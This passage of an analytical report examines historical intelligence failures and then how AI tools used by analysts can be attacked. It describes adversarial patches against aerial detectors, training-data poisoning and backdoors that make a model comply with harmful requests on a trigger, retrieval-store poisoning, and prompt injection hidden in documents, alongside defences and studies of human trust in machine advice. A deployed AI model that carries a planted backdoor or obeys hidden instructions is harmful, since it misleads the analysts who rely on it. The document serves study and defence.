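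This is strong evidence for a fixed belief, but the organisation strengthened that belief. Military intelligence had a near monopoly on national assessments, so no strong rival could challenge its view. The commission wanted other bodies to produce assessments too.

Bar-Joseph also describes secret listening devices that Israel had installed in Egypt to warn of war. By his account, Zeira did not activate them in time, while the defence minister and the chief of staff thought they were working and found their silence reassuring. Leaders can therefore over-rely on a technical system even when they are not getting advice from a computer, and in this case they made an error of omission. Greater accuracy would not have helped them, because the devices were switched off.

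Some of the input was false because Egypt had disguised its preparations as an exercise. The case shows that intelligence can fail without AI, and that a simple lack of evidence does not explain this failure. It does not show how much of the blame belongs to the belief and how much to the organisation that protected it.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and helped to classify them. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, as an attacker might, but the official investigation found that Aegis data had correctly shown it climbing.

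The case is a common example of people rejecting a machine that was right. Kahn and colleagues (2026) use it to illustrate the harm algorithm aversion can do, and state that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. Ding claims only that the system provided the correct altitude information. The difference matters because a crew can only reject an output that it has seen and understood. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported the official finding as a misinterpretation of the data on altitude, speed and bearing, which is not quite the same as disbelieving it.

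Investigators at the time proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a trained team unconsciously ignores or misreads whatever does not fit the situation it expects. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had suggested one for that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never received the "clear evidence" he thought he needed that the plane was not joining the fight, according to *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, another Los Angeles Times report. So the captain himself may not have seen the correct altitude and dismissed it.

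Later studies put more weight on information overload and poor displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work it out during a battle by subtracting altitudes taken at different moments, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether aircraft were climbing or descending. His managers objected that display space was limited and that more information might overload the crew. The Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

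Automation may even have created the false descent. Radar systems give each aircraft a track number, and Flight 655's was 4474. A reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, suggests that Aegis automatically replaced the airliner's number with one that another ship had entered, and that 4474 then went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for an update on 4474 would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. Ding treats this as possible but unproven. If it is right, some crew members who reported a descent were trusting the computer, and the textbook example of algorithm aversion is partly an example of over-reliance on automation.

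The closest comparison is with the USS Sides, a nearby ship whose crew judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, an account published by the Iran Chamber Society. A correct judgment was therefore possible, though the crew of the Sides were probably under less pressure.

Nobody had falsified the input. The case also shows that an accurate system is not enough to prevent disaster, and simple obedience to a faulty classification explains it poorly. The evidence does not settle whether expectation or bad design did more to mislead the crew. Settling that would require knowing what each operator had on the screen.

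### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18C about a week later, killing its pilot. Between those incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and hit it, without casualties. By Ding's count, these three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

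The shootdowns look like clear errors of commission, because the crews accepted a wrong identification. In some incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but this did not prevent the mistake. Kahn warns that the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security.

The Army had decided how much checking there would be. The 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues found that official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave little time for a decision. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. The Navy's Aegis could perform similar functions, but the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft and taught them that the identification equipment might fail. This difference is hard to explain by the psychology of individual operators. The Navy's approach had its own risks,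 as the Vincennes showed.

People in the Army also knew about the Patriot's weaknesses. Its equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in training exercises. Tests had shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it.

The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much better, because they too would have lacked the time and information to overrule the system. A sceptical operator could have held fire, but might then have let a real missile through. If Ding is right, the crew trusted the system but that trust does not explain the shootdown, since distrust would have given them no better way to tell a friendly jet from a missile.

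The loss of the F/A-18C fits Perrow's theory better. When several Patriot radars positioned close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, an interaction that designers would have struggled to foresee. The two shootdowns may therefore have had partly different causes, even though the final human action was much the same.

No enemy had falsified the data, so deception does not explain the failure. A purely personal explanation is also unlikely, because the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system.

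### Hindsight and interested investigators

Investigators know the outcome, so they know which reports to look for. In the spring of 1973, Israel also received warnings of an Egyptian attack. Zeira discounted them, and no attack came. In October he reasoned in much the same way and was wrong. An investigator who studies only failures will nearly always find someone who ignored a good warning, but will miss the bad warnings that people were right to ignore.

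Evidence recorded before a failure partly protects against hindsight. Between September 1987 and March 1988, the US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, interviewed people about the testing of Aegis. It found that crews in tests could work out the general direction, timing and type of the threat in advance. Its report appeared three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown, but the interviews had ended before the shootdown, so knowledge of it could not have shaped them.

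Official accounts have a different problem, since the people who write them often have something to protect. Crowe first announced that Flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. But Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

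Fogarty corrected the facts but took a narrow view of the causes. Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, and leaked findings then blamed the sailors. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page report, and none to RCA. Military boards of inquiry usually consist of operators who prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials, so they tend not to examine the design process. Yet the Los Angeles Times's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon had decided to modify the displays, which suggests that officials saw a design problem even though they had publicly blamed the crew for the mistakes.

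Critics of the official version have interests too. An engineer who says he warned his managers decades ago may be right, but he also escapes blame if people believe him. The Israeli government appointed the Agranat Commission, which blamed military officers and cleared the prime minister and the defence minister of direct responsibility. A service under investigation today might find it convenient to blame a software supplier, and the supplier to blame the analyst who clicked "accept".

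Findings that go against the investigators' own side deserve more weight. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory began the Patriot Vigilance Project to study whether operators had been alert and disciplined enough. Its researchers ended up reviewing 20 years of the system's development. They warned against blaming the crews too much and traced the trouble to faulty concepts the Army had accepted at the start.

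## Laboratory attacks on the models that analysts use

Computer scientists have attacked trained models to learn how easily an opponent could mislead them. The failures of 1973, 1988 and 2003 offer no evidence on this question, because no enemy tampered with a computer in any of them. An evasion attack alters the input to a model that has already been trained. Data poisoning plants material in the data from which a model learns or retrieves. Prompt injection hides an instruction in a document that a language model processes.

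These experiments record whether a model's output changed, which is only the first step in a successful deception.

### How a small change defeats an image model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. The picture is a list of brightness values, one for each pixel. The attacker looks for a change to those values that makes the classifier return a different label, while keeping the change to each pixel within a small limit so that the picture looks the same to a person.

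A hypothetical example shows how small changes add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 65,536 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. A total above zero means "tank", and a total of 3 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. An attacker can alter each pixel by up to 1 per cent of the brightness range. Darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one by the full 1 per cent lowers the total from 3 by about 6.6 (65,536 × 0.01 × 0.01), and the model's confidence in "tank" drops to about 3 per cent. Random speckle of the same strength would typically change the total by only 0.03, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

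Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave enough like one for the attack to work when the input changes only slightly. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) credit a team led by Szegedy with first showing that changes invisible to the human eye could make an image model give a wrong label with high confidence.

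That kind of attack requires control of the image file. To use it on satellite pictures, an opponent would have to break into the network that carries them. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an intruder with such access could probably do far more damage in other ways. They make an exception for cases where one organisation collects the images and another processes them, because someone could alter the files in transit. This might apply to an intelligence service that buys pictures from a commercial satellite firm.

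### Patterns on real vehicles

An attacker can also change the scene instead of the image file by printing a pattern, called an adversarial patch, and placing it on or near the object. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the image. Because the attacker does not know exactly how the patch will appear in the image, a program simulates many sizes, rotations and light levels and adjusts the pattern until it lowers the detector's average score across them.

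Du and colleagues ran one of the first physical tests of attacks on detectors that analyse aerial images. They trained a car detector based on YOLOv3, a widely used open model, and printed two designs: a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof, and a set of three long strips to lay on the ground around the car. Seen from a building, 40 metres up, a car surrounded by strips scored 0.29, compared with 0.91 for a bare car. Two cars with roof sheets, seen from a drone at 60 metres, scored 0.32 and 0.40 instead of more than 0.9. At the 0.5 cut-off the team used when labelling its images, the detector would have missed all three cars.

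The attackers had two large advantages. They knew everything about the detector, and they designed the patterns using hundreds of photographs of the street and car park where they later tested them. An opponent could easily photograph its own base from a drone, but it would not normally have the other side's detector.

Hartnett and colleagues, most of whom worked at the RAND Corporation, got very different results when they attacked four versions of another common detector. Pasting their larger patch into digital images cut one version's accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.02, while an untrained pattern of the same size had no effect. They then printed patches on sheets 1.2 metres square, fixed them to a Jeep or laid them along its route in the Californian desert, and filmed the Jeep from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

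The patches more likely failed because of their size than because of the printing, since the printed sheets produced false detections when the team photographed them close up with a phone. A patch 160 pixels wide in a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels covers a square 48 metres across on the ground, about forty times the width of the printed sheet. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size was enough to cancel its effect. The team trained only one of its patches at varying scales, and its detectors were not state of the art. The failure is therefore good evidence that an attack that works on a computer does not automatically work in a desert, but weaker evidence about an opponent who designs a pattern for the right size from the start, as Du and colleagues did.

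Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used simulation to separate the effects of height and angle. They designed a two-metre roof decal in colours that their printer could reproduce, and tested it on a model that labels every pixel of an image. When the simulated camera looked almost straight down, the decal hid 69 per cent of vehicles from a height of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. Averaged over all heights, its success rate fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

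Patterns tailored to a single picture hid the vehicle in all 24 test pictures. The decal, a printable pattern that had to work for every vehicle, height and position, hid it 42 per cent of the time. An opponent who has to choose the paint before the satellite passes faces the decal's harder task.

Shrestha and colleagues' physical trial used two die-cast model vehicles, with the camera distance scaled to match. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded, but the trial was too small to show that the simulation was wrong. The simulated success rate was 12.1 per cent, and even a true rate of 13.3 per cent would produce 21 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The researchers also warn against treating the result as a test on full-size vehicles outdoors.

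They cite two earlier papers as independent evidence that such attacks are weaker in the physical world. One is the desert test. The other, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), should probably not count as a separate field trial. Its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and both papers describe the same ten-storey viewpoint, drone height and patch dimensions. Its digital results are more useful. A patch on a car's roof cut a detector's accuracy from 56 to 6 per cent, but a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20 per cent, so much of the drop came simply from covering part of the car.

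Shrestha and colleagues found the same problem in tests on object detectors, where an ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success. Without this comparison, a published success rate can make an attack look far more effective than it is.

Higher success rates come from other settings. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that patterned clothing hid people from detectors more than 90 per cent of the time at most viewing angles. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage covering the whole body of a 1:18 scale model vehicle succeeded in 66 to 73 per cent of attempts, depending on the family of models attacked. Satellite images show much less detail. At its design height, the simulated decal spanned about 36 pixels, each covering less than 6 centimetres of ground. In a satellite image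 with 30-centimetre pixels, it would span fewer than seven. A pattern across a hangar roof or a ship's deck would be large enough to overcome this limit, but none of these overhead trials included one.

A person who opens the photograph may well notice a loud pattern on a car's roof. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) proposes patterns in a fixed palette that look more like current military camouflage, but explicitly does not claim that they would hide anything in the field. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch should have to outperform cheap alternatives. A tarpaulin, for example, hides a car from both people and software. A patch is therefore most useful against an intelligence service whose software selects which photographs people open.

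### Protecting image models

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model with altered pictures, then add those pictures, correctly labelled, to its training data. The model then resists similar attacks better, but it is less protected against patterns unlike those in the training set. The method also takes extra computing time and often makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. Hartnett and colleagues think the defender is generally at a disadvantage because an attacker can switch to a newer method.

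Other defences look for the patch and blur it or paint over it. Woo and Lee cite a comparison of such defences which found that locating a patch accurately does not reliably restore the detector's performance. Shrestha and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that smooth, printable decals would be harder to find than the busy patterns researchers usually use to test these defences.

A defender with video can compare frames and check any car that vanishes and reappears as the camera moves. A satellite image of the same yard from another angle may provide a similar check, because the decals performed badly when they weren't viewed from directly overhead.

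Comparing data from different sensors is probably the strongest protection against this trick, and it also makes decoys more expensive. All the overhead trials used ordinary cameras, and a sheet of printed paper does little to change a vehicle's heat or radar reflection. But the service has to pay for the extra pass and wait for it.

In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) put patterns around the target and left the target uncovered, so inspecting the vehicle would not reveal the attack. They exploited aerial detectors' heavy dependence on surroundings such as the road or the parking bay, and they report that the attack transferred well between detectors. Woo and Lee also found ground strips more effective than roof sheets in digital tests, though the physical results they present favour the roof. They suggest that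 strips are more sensitive to small placement errors and that a roof sheet stays with the car.

### Planting samples in training data

Poisoning happens earlier, while a model is learning. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) defines it as intentionally manipulating training datasets, pre-trained models or the knowledge sources that feed them. An opponent may not need to break into a classified system, because it can leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. The analyst who later sees the effects may never see that material.

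Hershkovitz compares an AI system to a building with three storeys, for data, algorithms and applications, and argues that damage on one floor can spread to the others. In the railway-yard example, an opponent might publish thousands of pictures of tanks captioned as harvesters. A model trained on them would learn to label tanks as harvesters, and the minister's brief would eventually misidentify an armoured brigade as farm equipment.

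Some poisoning is crude and immediately visible. Conversations with users rapidly changed the behavior of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. A backdoor is more useful to an intelligence opponent. A model with a backdoor works normally on ordinary input but gives the output the attacker chose when a trigger appears, such as a phrase in a document or a mark on a vehicle.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors because the test data almost never contain the trigger. A service could run 10,000 pictures through a poisoned model and get the accuracy it expected. It could try to guess a text trigger, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. Hershkovitz calls this kind of attack dormant poisoning and notes that an opponent could prepare it years ahead and activate it in a crisis.

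Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1 per cent, to poison a model. This made large language models seem safer, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

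The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The standard training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set, each containing a trigger followed immediately by gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

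The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned text was 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

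The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In those tests, the planted examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

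These results are strong evidence of how many samples an attacker needs, but they do not demonstrate a complete attack on a working system. Developers train models further before release. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive that training, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. Their largest model was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

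The planted behaviour matters too. Analysts would immediately notice gibberish and stop using the tool, so an opponent would prefer a model that leaves one brigade out of its summaries whenever a certain phrase appears. Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviour needs more planted samples. They cite an earlier experiment that is closer to slanting an assessment, in which about 100 planted examples during fine-tuning made a model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative.

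An attacker also needs access to the training data, which is harder to get for some models than for others. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of one common training set. That is more than a thousand times the share in their largest experiment. Any system built on a public language model may therefore be exposed. A vehicle detector that an intelligence service trains on its own classified pictures is much better protected, though perhaps not completely, because the opponent controls how its vehicles look when the satellite passes. The opponent could paint the same odd mark on every decoy for years, wait for the service to train its detector to associate the mark with decoys, and then paint it on real tanks.

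Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gives four cases, but none shows a state corrupting an intelligence service's model. One is the chatbot Tay, whose users were members of the public. Another is a research study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The other two concern material inserted into sources such as Wikipedia, including by the Russian-linked Pravda network. Israel's cyber directorate and its defence ministry's research directorate supported the work, and both have a professional interest in taking the threat seriously. The cases are good evidence that poisoning is possible, but weaker evidence that anyone has used it successfully against analysts.

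### Why poison is hard to remove

The obvious defence is to filter the training data. The largest of these training sets would contain about 155 million documents if each were as long as the poisoned ones. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would also discard about 155,000 harmless ones. Losing them would barely affect the model. But an intelligence service that wanted to know whether an opponent had poisoned the data would need people to examine every flagged document.

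A filter is unlikely to catch all 250 poisoned documents. Hershkovitz notes that screening tools have difficulty detecting samples that an attacker has designed to look valid. Souly and colleagues point to a method that teaches a model a particular response without including it in the training text, so a search for suspicious answers would find nothing.

Inspecting the finished model takes considerable resources and can miss small distortions. Engineers can try to prune the parts that carry a backdoor or make the model unlearn it, but Hershkovitz considers these methods immature. Further training on clean data may help, as the language-switching experiment suggests, but a service that does not know the trigger cannot easily check whether the backdoor is gone.

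With provenance checks, a service does not need to recognise poisoned data by its content. If it records where all its data came from, it can exclude unreliable sources and later remove everything from a source it no longer trusts. However, a strict provenance rule would exclude many of the anonymous posts and obscure local websites that open-source intelligence partly depends on. Good records also do not protect against a trusted source that has copied a forgery.

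Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will get through and to practise working with plausible but unreliable output.

### Planted documents in a retrieval store

An opponent who can influence the documents a model looks up does not need to influence its training. Many language tools search a store of documents each time an analyst asks a question and pass the few passages that match best to the model, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it is popular because staff can update the store without retraining the model.

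Suppose the store holds a million reports and an analyst asks where a certain brigade is. The software finds the five closest matches and passes them to the model. Four of them are forged local news items, planted by an opponent, that name the brigade and place it in the wrong town. These four make up 0.0004 per cent of the store but 80 per cent of what the model receives. The opponent only has to outrank the few honest reports that would otherwise have come top for that question.

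The technique has a long history outside AI. Hershkovitz lists networks of websites that link to one another to raise their search rankings, spam pages that distort search results, and sustained ideological editing of Wikipedia. A search engine at least shows the user strange web addresses, which an AI summary may leave out.

Retrieval poisoning works faster than poisoning a training set, because a forged article can affect an answer as soon as the software adds it to the document store. It is also easier to undo, because an investigator can find the article in the store and delete it, while a backdoor is spread through a model's parameters. To find the article, the investigator needs a log of which passages the model received for each answer. McMahon's demand that summaries quote and cite the original record would also help, if the analyst follows the citation.

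### Instructions hidden in a document

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives the analyst's request and the documents for analysis as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish a command from quoted text. A captured report might contain, in tiny or white lettering, an instruction for any software to omit all mention of a bridge. A person would not see the instruction, but the model would process it and might follow it.

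Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which an intruder types a command into a form field meant for data such as a surname. Programmers largely solved that problem by keeping commands separate from data. Language models have no equally firm separation, although developers mark untrusted parts of the input and train models to give less weight to instructions in documents.

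The possible harm grows with what the model can do. A tool that only summarises can produce a bad summary. An agent, a model that chooses its own steps and uses other software, can also run searches, open files and send messages, so an injected instruction could make it skip a source or reveal to an outsider which questions the service is asking.

Filters that remove instructions from documents suit intelligence work badly, because intercepted military orders consist largely of instructions and are some of the most valuable material. A safer approach is to limit the tool's powers, so that a model that reads outside documents cannot send out or delete anything. This limits the damage but makes the tool somewhat less convenient. It does not stop the model from leaving the bridge out of an analyst's summary, since omitting a sentence requires no special powers. Comparing the summary with one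 from a different model might reveal the omission, unless both models follow the hidden instruction.

Published research gives little idea of how often such attacks would succeed against analysts' tools. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues reviewed 74 studies for *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) and found that researchers had tested agents "exclusively under benign conditions". The literature covered poisoned databases of cyber threats and misinformation in open-source communities, but none of the papers presenting an agent included such attacks in its evaluation.

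Researchers have done little to measure even the mistakes that models make when no one is attacking them. More than 20 of the studies listed invented facts as a concern, but only one open-source system had a measured overall rate, which was 4 per cent under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

The review also shows how much results can depend on the choice of test. In one benchmark, a model answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, compared with 72 per cent for human experts. But when other researchers tested models on the sequence of tasks an analyst performs, from sorting reports to writing one, none reached an acceptable standard on the more complex tasks. Similarly, a low rate of successful injections on short, tidy test documents could make models look safer than they would be in real work.

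### Forty posts and one author

An opponent can also publish the same false claim many times, so that one source looks like many. A formula from survey statistics shows how little the copies should add. If the errors in n reports have an average correlation of r, the reports together are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. The correlation is 0 when the reports go wrong separately and 1 when they always go wrong together. Forty posts with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent posts, but a tool that counts posts treats r as 0 and counts all 40. Adding another thousand such posts hardly changes the formula's result, because it cannot exceed 1 / r.

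Software can easily remove exact copies of a post. But an opponent with a language model can write forty different versions, each with its own spelling mistakes and invented witness, and a filter that only removes exact copies will keep them all. A better check compares when the accounts appeared, whom they follow and which details they share. This takes longer and also makes errors, because real events produce bursts of similar posts too. When a bridge collapses, hundreds of people film it from the same embankment within minutes, and a filter that removes sudden bursts of similar posts may discard their videos.

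### What the attacker knows, and what outsiders cannot test

Du and colleagues, like Woo and Lee, gave their attackers complete knowledge of the model. Du and colleagues defend this as the worst case for the defender, and it is realistic when a service uses a model that anyone can download. If a service trains its own model and keeps it secret, the opponent has to build a pattern using a substitute model and hope that it also works against the real one.

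It is hard to predict how well an attack designed against one model will work on another. Shrestha and colleagues built their printable decal with full access to two models and then tried it on others. It hid about 15 per cent of vehicles from the pixel-labelling model they had designed it against and 2 per cent from a larger model in the same family. It also hid 78 per cent from an older model that the optimiser had no access to, an anomalous result according to the paper. Keeping a model secret therefore gives some protection, but a service cannot know how much without testing its own model. An opponent who cannot see the model's output will not know either, and may have to risk real vehicles on a pattern that does nothing.

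DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has set up the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to address this lack of realistic testing. It aims to build a red team for AI in military equipment, which is a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. SABER focuses on the battlefield, so the security of analysts' document stores is at most a related problem. Outsiders are also unlikely to see detailed results, because publishing working attacks on fielded systems would help the opponents those systems are meant to watch.

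A red team that reports no successful attacks may have attacked badly. In one test, Shrestha and colleagues' decal had almost no effect on a certain type of network, a result that could easily have been mistaken for immunity. The cause was a fault in their own optimisation software. After they repaired it, the decal hid 5.9 per cent of vehicles from that network, compared with 0.3 per cent for an ordinary decal.

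## Experiments and surveys on how far people follow machine advice

A wrong label from an image model does damage only once a person accepts it. The analyst in the railway-yard example can easily open the original photograph and overrule the model. Researchers have tried to measure how often people in her position do so, usually by giving volunteers a short task and advice that is sometimes wrong. They know the right answer to every question, so they can count mistakes exactly, which an intelligence service can rarely do with its own judgements. However, few of the volunteers have been analysts, and the tasks are much simpler than predicting what a neighbouring army will do.

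### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in 2022 across nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, with feedback on whether they were right. In the next ten rounds they had either ten or seven seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. The last five rounds were harder, and in some, one of the three features was completely hidden.

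After each first answer, a supposed team member offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

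Participants made an initial choice before hearing the advice, so the researchers could see when it changed their minds. Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They were most willing to follow a thoroughly tested human, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing, apparently because they expected it to perform better than a human at that stage.

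### The effect of a little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about the technology and whether they had used it or written code. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent near the middle of the scale and then fell to 16 per cent at the top. When people were scored only on how much they had heard or read about AI, the rate rose from 19 to 29 per cent and then fell to 22 per cent.

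Their proposed explanation is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Someone who has never used AI may be wary of it. A person who has used it a few times has seen it work but has not yet seen it fail, while an expert has seen both. If this is right, a short introductory course could make analysts more trusting of AI.

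But switching is only a rough measure of over-trust. Because half the advice was right, many of the people who switched were correcting their own mistakes. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

Horowitz and Kahn partly address this problem in the same paper. Among people who had done badly in practice, they checked whether each switch that followed AI advice had corrected a mistake or created one. About half the switches were corrections among those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Experience therefore seems to help people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them less easily swayed.

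The top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The survey also took place before most people had used a chatbot. A level of AI experience that is average today may have been well above average in 2022, so the peak might now fall in a different group.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of whom will become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

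The researchers counted errors of commission only in the easier rounds, where a participant could always find the right answer by looking carefully. They classed following the algorithm's wrong advice as automation bias and failing to follow its right advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
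| Did not follow right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of following advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The public's 9.0 per cent and 18.2 per cent measure the same behaviour with different denominators. The lower figure is the number of errors divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. The advice was wrong in about half of the 1,592 rounds, or roughly 796, and 143 errors in 796 rounds is 18 per cent. The published 18.2 per cent comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The same division for the cadets gives 7.8 per cent, close to the model's 8.3 per cent.

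The higher figures are more useful for intelligence work because they estimate how often people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. The cadets did so less than half as often as the public. The cadets' figure is less certain because it is based on only 20 errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

The aversion figures are harder to accept. The advice was right in about 796 of the public's rounds, and participants didn't switch in 718 of them, or nine in ten. Many of them had probably already given the right answer. The paper describes a filter that keeps only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but such a filter would have left about half as many rounds as the table contains. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in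 one's own answer. The numbers do not establish their conclusion that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

The same problem makes the rates for wrong advice too low in one respect. Some participants had already made the mistake that the algorithm then recommended, so they could not switch to it. Among those who started with the right answer, the share who switched to the algorithm's wrong answer must have been higher than 18.2 per cent.

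### Whether training explains the cadets' results

The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* goes further than the evidence. The researchers did not test the cadets before and after a course, or compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets differed from the public sample in many other ways. They were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public. The cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public. They also took the test three years later than the public did, after far more exposure to AI tools.

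Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison across those three years by arguing that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. They adjusted for several of the other differences, and the gap remained, but their model does not adjust for nationality. None of the individual traits in the model, including background in AI, predicted who would follow wrong advice, so better knowledge of AI is a weak explanation for the cadets' performance. The researchers suggest that the cause may be military training in making decisions under pressure, but it could also be whatever leads a person to apply to West Point or to answer a professor's voluntary survey carefully.

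Even if training is the cause, few serving soldiers have had as much as the cadets. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' preparation was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

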